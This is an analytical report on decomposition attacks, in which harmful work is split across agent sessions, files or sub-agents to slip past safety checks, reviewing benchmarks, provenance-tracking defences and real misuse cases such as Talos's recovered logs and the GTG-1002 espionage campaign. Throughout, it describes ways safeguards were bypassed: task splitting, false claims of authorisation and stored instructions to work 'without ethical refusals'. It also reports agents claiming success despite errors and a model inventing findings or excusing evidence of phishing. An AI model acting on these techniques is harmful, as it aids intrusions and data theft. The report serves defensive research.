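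The vinegar note is the same harmless text all week. Anyone looking for the purpose could first notice it in the folder, before any context contains all the fragments. On Friday one context contains all the notes, so an exchange classifier can evaluate both the fragments and the recipe. But it doesn't have the earlier conversations, and somebody writing a family cookbook might have a very similar folder.

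The company would have less evidence if Friday's agent ran a program to merge the notes without opening them itself. The fragments would be combined only in the folder, and a safeguard that checks contexts would find only a request to run a program.

The model's provider can read the folder if it is on the provider's servers. If the customer runs the agent software on a laptop, the provider receives only the text that the software sends to the model.

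### How well agents finish a task left in pieces

DecompBench, the benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tests this arrangement with harmful tasks split into subtasks. The researchers cleared the conversation between subtasks to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. Only the files, databases and other services carry over, so the subtasks are connected only through this software.

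The researchers began with a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack templates by hand in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each template is a graph whose arrows show which steps need the results of earlier ones. A program filled the templates with actions from the catalogue, GPT-4o turned the results into written tasks, and the researchers checked every task themselves. GPT-4o then divided the 253 tasks into 1,522 subtasks, an average of six per task.

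Three safety classifiers, from Meta, IBM and the developers of Qwen, labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless. They classified each subtask without its parent task or neighbouring subtasks. One person also labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks, and agreed with Meta's classifier on 94.7%, IBM's on 97.3% and Qwen's on 98.7%.

That agreement supports the claim that most of the subtasks look harmless to a person too, but it is much weaker evidence about the few suspicious ones. Each classifier would have flagged only about five subtasks in a sample of that size, so a classifier and the person could agree nearly all the time even if they flagged entirely different subtasks.

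A small share of suspicious subtasks can still matter to a defender. If a classifier flags 3% of subtasks and the flags are independent, the chance that it flags at least one subtask in a task of six is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

Flags probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower the figure. Even if they don't, checking each subtask on its own would miss most of these attacks.

The success rates in the earlier comparison include only tasks that an agent completed in full. The researchers also counted checkpoints, the separate changes that a successful attack must make, such as a new row in a database. They judged about three-quarters of the checkpoints by fixed rules and used GPT-4o to help judge the rest.

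| Agent's model | Checkpoints passed, whole tasks | Checkpoints passed, split tasks | Failed split tasks that included a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.7% | 61.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.8% | 70.2% | 32.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 14.6% | 72.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 87.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.4% | 87.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 39.2% | 64.5% | 2.8% |

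Opus 5 completed fewer than half of the split tasks but made more than 60% of the required changes, so an attack that isn't completed can still do part of its damage.

Refusals explain at most a third of the failures. More often the agent tried and made a mistake, and for four of the seven models the most common mistake was using a service incorrectly. Passing material through files also caused errors. In one task, an agent misread a colleague's reply and stored the wrong value, which every later step then used. The agent never checked the value, and it reported success throughout. In 57% of GPT-5 mini's failures, the first error came in the last third of the sequence, after much of the work was done.

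A human attacker could do better by reading each result and correcting mistakes before sending the next subtask. The benchmark leaves defences to later work, but its scoring suggests one. Most checkpoints are rules that inspect the environment after the agent has finished, and a database owner could run similar rules. However, the owner usually wouldn't know which changes to look for, as the researchers did.

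### The provenance gap

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that agents often produced results their instructions prohibited when an attacker split the work across sessions that shared only stored files. They attribute this to a provenance gap, in which a system does not record where stored material came from or why someone requested it. A check on a later session may have access to a stored file but no information about the earlier request.

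A single job can also span several sessions, even if the customer started it only once. Lin and colleagues count a new session whenever the software clears the context, starts a fresh copy of the agent, or hands the work to an agent in another role without sharing the previous agent's working notes.

Instead of tracking provenance, a company could try collecting all the requests and judging them together. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only the small requests at the end of each split, it detected 47% of the attacks. When they gave it the full sequence with unrelated requests mixed in, it detected 26%. These rates may be a poor guide to how well it would detect dangerous tasks, because most of the 53 test tasks were ordinary questions, such as which hotel in Paris has the highest rating. These questions broke the rules only because the operator had forbidden the agent to reveal exact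 values from its files, so a judge looking for harm had little to detect.

Many agents save a short summary of their work instead of a full log, which widens the gap. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can keep the part that leads to a later action while losing the suspicious wording and the source. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports a related failure in plain-text memory, where agents attribute facts to the wrong source and give them unwarranted authority.

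If the software stores a memory without its source, nobody can reliably add the source afterwards. A later check can examine only the text, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out. Relying on the agent to correct its own memory doesn't seem to work either. In *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), researchers told agents at the start of a session that they could inspect their memory files, edit them and challenge suspicious entries. Over five opportunities to act on a planted entry, the agents made no voluntary corrections.

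### What a provenance record would hold

The software around the agent therefore has to make the record when it saves the material. Lin and colleagues propose attaching three tags to every stored file. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, built a more detailed record for entries in an agent's memory. For Monday's note, a record that combined these proposals might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the vinegar note | Proposed by |
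|---|---|---|
| Session | Monday's session | Lin and colleagues |
| Request | "Which vinegar suits tomatoes?" | Lin and colleagues |
| Agent's role | Cooking assistant | Lin and colleagues |
| Writer | The agent, not the customer or a website | Ouyang and Hou |
| Source and context | Fingerprints of the original data and of the context | Ouyang and Hou |
| Parents | Earlier notes that the agent used | Ouyang and Hou |
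| Trust level | Trusted | Ouyang and Hou |
| Changes | Any later summary or rewording | *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* |

A fingerprint here is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. If the text changes, so does the code. An investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm that a transcript is the right one, but cannot reconstruct the transcript from it. The investigator therefore cannot learn the customer's purpose from a fingerprint of Monday's context unless the company also kept the conversation. The request tag stores the customer's words, which makes it more useful for learning that purpose but also more intrusive.

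Ouyang and Hou also sign every record cryptographically and enter it in an append-only log. Deleting a note adds an entry about the deletion, so an attacker cannot remove a step from the history without leaving a record.

### When the software checks the record

MemLineage uses the record to assign a trust level when the agent writes a note, show that level beside the text when an agent reads the note, and check the level again before any sensitive action, such as sending money or running code.

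The hardest part is labelling a note that the agent has written from other notes. MemLineage's scale runs from 0 for trusted material to 3 for material from outside, and the new note takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it enough:

level of new note = max { level of p : w(p) > τ }

Here p is a parent note, w(p) is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how much p influenced the new note, and τ is a threshold. Suppose the agent writes a new note from a trusted note with influence 0.8 and a paragraph from a stranger's website with influence 0.4. If τ is 0.3, the new note gets level 3. If τ is 0.5, the website's paragraph no longer counts, so the new note gets level 0.

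Repeated rewriting can hide the source in the same way. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further rewriting, so the fifth link in the chain has a weight of

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

A threshold of 0.3 would detect the first four links but miss the fifth. By default, MemLineage trusts a note that has no sufficiently influential parent, so it would trust the note at the fifth link. An operator can reverse that default but would get more false alarms.

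In tests with scripted attacks, MemLineage blocked all three kinds of memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants text for the agent to act on later. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports that a related defence, which fixes the origin of each entry when the agent writes it, kept the success rate of such attacks at 0% even when up to eight sessions separated planting from use. Without the defence, the rate was 51% to 61%.

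Lin and colleagues propose a different check for tasks that a user splits on purpose. When an agent opens several files, a monitor would receive their tags and flag combinations whose original purposes do not fit together. If the customer had asked about vinegar for a school project, onions for a restaurant menu and thickening for a relative's diet, Friday's request to combine all three would look odd. The check could easily raise false alarms, because a busy household might have the same mixture in its folder for innocent reasons. The researchers have not built it, and they leave false alarms and storage requirements to future work.

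### What a provenance record would miss

MemLineage treats the user's prompts as trusted, which makes sense when the threat is a malicious website. In the sauce attack, however, every note comes from the customer's questions. MemLineage's records would be accurate, but it would count every note as trusted and let the agent combine them.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious user when someone else, such as an employer, operates the agent. The operator decides in advance which tools the agent may use and where data may go. The software keeps fingerprints of short passages the agent reads and compares them with whatever the agent is about to send or save outside the permitted area. If an employee has the agent open a secret recipe on Monday and email part of it to a friend on Friday, the system can block the email without inferring the employee's intent. The system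 also accepts approvals only from the surrounding software, so a stored note claiming that the boss has agreed does not count as approval.

This protection disappears when people run their own agents, because the operator and the attacker are then the same person. It also wouldn't stop the customer with the cooking questions, who never opens the company's recipe. The facts about vinegar and onions come from the model's training, and no rule forbids sharing them.

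Rewording can defeat the comparison even when there is a protected source. In one test, the system blocked an agent that tried to delete emails using a forged approval. The agent rewrote the details of its request, and a later attempt reached the simulated deletion tool. The evaluated software also kept a limited number of fingerprints and dropped the oldest first, so a busy agent's record of Monday's file might have been gone by Friday.

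The same comparison interferes with ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 harmless file-processing tasks, and their system denied at least one action in six of them. Only one of the eight denials correctly applied the operator's rules. Five blocked legitimate reuse of a file's contents, and two came from confusion over file names. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

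For split tasks, the most useful property would be what Zhang and colleagues call decomposition invariance, meaning that the system reaches the same verdict on a harmful result however an attacker divides the work. They present this as a research goal and have not shown that AGATE achieves it.

A record of purpose has a simpler weakness as well. It stores the reason that the customer gave, and the customer can lie.

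### When a coordinating agent divides the task

In some products a coordinating model, called an orchestrator, divides each request among other agents, so the user doesn't have to divide it. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026), found that in simulated office tasks, one routine-sounding request could lead an orchestrator to write a plan that broke company policy even though each step passed the safety classifiers.

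In one example, a user wants board members to have live customer figures on their personal devices. One agent retrieves the records, another reformats them and a third publishes them through an outside service. Each step is routine, but the result puts personal data outside the company without the required approval. The user could be trying to steal the data, or could be an employee who has never read the policy.

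The agents that carry out the plan receive only their own steps. But the orchestrator wrote the plan, so unlike the customer's notes, all of it is in one context from the start. That makes the gap easier to close than in ordinary cross-context splitting, and Pramod and colleagues' suggestion to monitor the agent in charge applies directly.

Ahad and colleagues check the plan before any agent starts work. They first apply fixed rules that trace the data through the steps to detect problems such as bulk records going to an outside address. Then a language model reads the full plan and has to name the policy clause that the plan breaks. They report that the two checks together detected all ten confirmed attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans.

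The first result is partly circular. An attack counted as confirmed only if the same language model had judged its plan unsafe, so that model could not miss one. The model was uncertain about the other four of the 14 scenarios, which were counted as failed attacks instead of missed ones. The paper's main table also marks only nine attacks as confirmed and lists the tenth separately because its harm was visible in a single step. The fixed rules are a fairer test because they weren't used to define a confirmed attack, and they caught nine of the ten. Zero false alarms in eight cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 30%.

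Ahad and colleagues also argue that no improvement to checks on single steps could close the gap, but their own data gives some reason to doubt this. When a language model scored each step alone for policy violations, 12 of the 14 plans had at least one step that scored at least four out of five, the threshold for counting a whole plan as a violation. That judge was too strict to use by itself, since it also objected to five of 14 versions rewritten to follow the policy. But the classifiers may have missed the problem partly because they were looking for toxic or dangerous text, when the harm came from sending ordinary business data to the wrong place.

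A check before the work starts also relies on the agents following the plan. If a step fails or a file contains something unexpected, the orchestrator may write a new plan, and the company would have to check that too.

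## What recorded misuse shows

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in experiments, where researchers decided how to divide the task. Outsiders learn how real attackers work only when someone recovers a log, a provider investigates an account or the police search a phone. In these records, some attackers split harmful work across sessions, but in many cases a lie was enough to get the model to help.

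### Logs from attackers' own machines

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave a log of prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco's security researchers collected such logs from attackers' machines for *Keep going bro, you've got this* (Cisco Talos, August 2026). The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). One machine can hold logs from many sessions, so investigators can read prompts together even if the model received them in separate contexts.

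Talos found that most of the time, users simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Many said they owned the computers they were targeting. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report security flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers practise on systems built for the purpose. Talos found no sophisticated encoding of the kind a reconstruction attack might use, but some attackers did split risky work across sessions and files, which Talos calls "an effective avenue to bypass guardrails".

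Talos lists splitting tasks across sessions as one of several methods and gives no count for any of them, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* made it the headline finding. The Talos researchers also did not test whether the same requests would have failed in a single session. Simply claiming to have permission often worked, so some of these attackers may not have needed to split anything. Programmers also spread ordinary projects over many sessions and files, so dividing work doesn't by itself show that someone wanted to hide its purpose.

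Five of Talos's cases show the range:

| Case | What the operator told the model | What else the model had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic | It was for testing protection on a home network | Later requests revealed a large number of connected Android TVs |
| A bulk email operation | The addresses belonged to the operator's own former users | The address lists had the names of other companies and products |
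| Access to camera-streaming sites without paying | It was a capture-the-flag contest | The targets appeared to be live services |
| A chatbot for cryptocurrency scams | All targets were "pre-approved" | The chatbot's instructions told it never to admit to being an AI |
| Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks | Each agent got a narrow task in neutral wording | One stage of an intrusion |

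Only Hephaestus kept the overall purpose out of each agent's task. The other four operators gave the model a false explanation, along with evidence that contradicted it. The email operator's model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". After the operator claimed the addresses as his own, the model reversed its assessment and made up a harmless reason for the names on the lists. A monitor could have noticed that contradiction from that session alone. The camera-site operator succeeded in viewing recordings while barely dividing the work, almost all of which took place in two very long sessions with more than 4,200 tool actions.

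The scam operator saved the false authorisation in the model's persistent memory, so it applied to every later session. This is close to the opposite of cross-context splitting, because it adds a false purpose to every context instead of leaving out the real one. It also puts the same suspicious text, including an instruction to work "without ethical refusals", in every session, where a safeguard can check it.

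Hephaestus is the closest match to the attacks in the experiments. Its operators defined more than a dozen agents with different roles and wrote 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage of an intrusion. No agent had the full objective. Talos found evidence of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that a model had refused. The playbooks together described the whole operation, but they were in the operators' files, so a check on one agent's context could not cover them.

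Even here, it is hard to tell how much splitting the work helped, because the neutral wording may have helped just as much. Talos also points out that there is nothing to bypass in a local model without safeguards. If the operators used one for some of the work, those results would not show that splitting got past a safeguard.

Another set of logs came from a server that an attacker had broken into and used as a base for further attacks. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that a friend of the researchers copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports more than 1,000 recovered sessions, with prompts that presented the tasks as authorised security testing. Because this false explanation was in the prompts, the number of sessions alone does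 not show that the attacker divided the work to hide its purpose.

### Switching models, and the effect of skill

Refusals sometimes delayed an attack without preventing it. One Spanish-speaking operator spent a lot of time trying to get a model to look for weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model refused, so he switched to one without safeguards, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The first model's provider would have had a record of the refusals but not of what he did with the second model.

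Talos also found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. The operator of the website-flooding tool understood little of the model's code. The model built the basic tool before it started refusing, but he then had to get past its refusals again for each repair. A better programmer could have fixed the first version alone. Another operator, whom Talos judged to be a junior-to-intermediate security worker, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked.

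Talos estimated people's skill from the same logs that recorded their results. People whose projects kept breaking would tend to look less skilled, so the link between skill and success may be weaker than it appears.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Unlike someone who recovers a log, a provider can examine activity across the accounts on its own service. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

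The group's software used Claude to break each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing stolen passwords, and hand them to separate Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and Anthropic reports that Claude carried them out without access to the broader malicious context. The software kept track of the attack and combined results from multiple sessions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the attackers had to check its results.

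The attackers also lied to Claude, claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. At least some of the tasks probably still looked like hacking after they were split, since the attackers would have had little need for a cover story if every task had looked innocent.

Other details in Anthropic's account suggest that some contexts contained a good deal of the attack. Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value, created an account through which the attackers could return, and kept files on the stolen passwords and the progress of the attack. An agent that writes or reads such files has much more than one harmless fragment. The attack's purpose may therefore have been absent from the contexts of the small tasks but partly visible in others, though disguised by a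 false explanation. Anthropic did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how many tasks were of each kind.

Even a provider that linked every session might not have exposed the cover story, because it would have had to ask someone other than the user whether the network's owner had agreed to a test.

Anthropic says that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not name the safeguard or say how long detection took. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. An attack's length and pace are visible only across many requests, so this case supports keeping records across sessions. But the attackers had already broken into some organisations before they were detected, and someone who asked a dozen questions over a month would leave no such pattern. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the operation and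 banned accounts as it identified them.

### Shared memory and stolen accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel, much as in GTG-1002. The operators also saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions, so each session could continue the work using what earlier ones had collected.

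This arrangement brought the purpose back into later contexts, where a safeguard could detect it. Agents working in parallel also get through more targets, so the operators had a reason to divide the work even if they had nothing to hide from the model. Dividing a task among agents therefore does not by itself show that the operators split it across contexts to evade safeguards.

Several groups in the same report used stolen API keys, the codes a business's software uses to call a model at the business's expense. One French-speaking political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and rotated between them, which mixed his requests with those of the keys' real owners. A defence that links requests by account would find only some of his requests under each account, and blocking an account would cut off the victim of the theft.

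### The Las Vegas explosion

Brown and colleagues introduce their threat model with a case that did not involve agents. On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier detonated explosives in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Fortune (2025) reported that he shot himself just before the blast and that police found he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. According to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion*, investigators extracted his chat history from a recovered phone.

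Brown and colleagues quote questions about possible targets, the speed of ammunition and the legality of fireworks as parts of a harmful task that each looked harmless alone, unlike an outright request for bomb-making instructions. Other accounts include more direct questions. NBC News' *Driver in Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion used ChatGPT to plan blast* reports that the driver asked how to put together an explosive and which laws he would have to get around. Scripps News' *Investigators* lists questions about the amount of explosives he would need and about buying a gun anonymously. A safeguard could flag several of these questions on their own.

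The soldier also seems to have done little to hide what he was doing. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports that he sent more than 17 prompts within an hour, and that those police displayed were in plain English with no jailbreak wording. In a statement carried by Fox News' *Las Vegas police, FBI verify Cybertruck explosion subject's email to podcaster*, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The warnings suggest that some of the danger was visible in the chat.

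This looks more like ordinary information-seeking than deliberate splitting, since people planning anything complicated tend to ask about one part at a time. The published accounts mention no false explanation, and it is unclear from them whether he asked everything in one conversation. A conversation monitor could have read all the questions together if he did, and the context probably included his purpose. If he used several conversations, some may have contained nothing worse than a question about fireworks. Police had released only some of the prompts when Tom's Hardware reported on them.

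Brown and colleagues also cite a report on people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities, and describe the cover letters and interview answers as fragments of a divided task. But honest applicants also need help with cover letters and interviews at different times, so the fraudsters did not have to invent a way to split the work.

A stateless check works the same way whether or not a user split a task on purpose, but the user's intent matters for Brown and colleagues' claim that decomposition attacks are common in practice. Their two examples show that harmful projects often consist of ordinary-looking requests, but they are weaker evidence that attackers commonly split tasks to get past safeguards.

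### Why these reports give no rate

Every case above became public because something went wrong for the attacker or an attack had already happened. An analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's automated safeguards and investigators found those accounts, so the figure leaves out any they missed, and they would be likely to miss well-executed cross-context splitting.

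The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, of whom 100 split their tasks across contexts and 900 give false explanations in one context. If the provider catches 2% of the people who split and 30% of the others, its records contain 2 cases of splitting and 270 of lying:

2 / (2 + 270) ≈ 0.7%

In this invented example, the true share of cases that involve splitting is 10%. If the provider publishes the ten most interesting cases and includes both that involve splitting, the share among published cases is 20%. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of selection, writing that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

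Talos's logs have a different bias. They don't depend on a provider noticing anything, so they can include attacks that every safeguard missed. But they come from people who carelessly exposed their own machines, and attackers who hide their purpose from a model may also be better at protecting their servers. The logs also come from coding tools, so they are a poor guide to people who ask questions in a chat window. FragBench has a related limitation because it builds its attacks from public incident reports.

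These differences may help explain why Talos reports that novices mostly got poor results, while Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. Exposed logs can include failed projects, whereas a report on the most notable operations will tend to include the novices who succeeded.

To estimate how common splitting is, a provider would have to take a random sample of users, including those no safeguard had flagged, and read each person's sessions together. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, a sample of 50,000 would contain about five. Reviewers might miss some of them, and the sample would include only some of the sessions of anyone who used stolen keys or several providers.
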